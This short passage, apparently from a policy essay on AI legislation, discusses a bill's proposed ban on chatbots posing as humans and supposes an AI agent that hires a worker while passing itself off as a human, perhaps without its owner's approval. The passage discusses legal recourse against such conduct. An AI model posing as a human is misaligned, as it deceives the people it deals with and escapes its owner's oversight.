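Even with a clear threshold, a duty of this kind would mostly concern people who seem likely to hurt themselves or others. The bill's proposed ban on chatbots posing as humans (DLA Piper, 2026) may be more relevant to AI agents. If that ban covered agents that hire people, a worker who discovered that a client was an AI agent posing as a human could report a breach of the law, even without knowing whether the agent's owner had approved the job.
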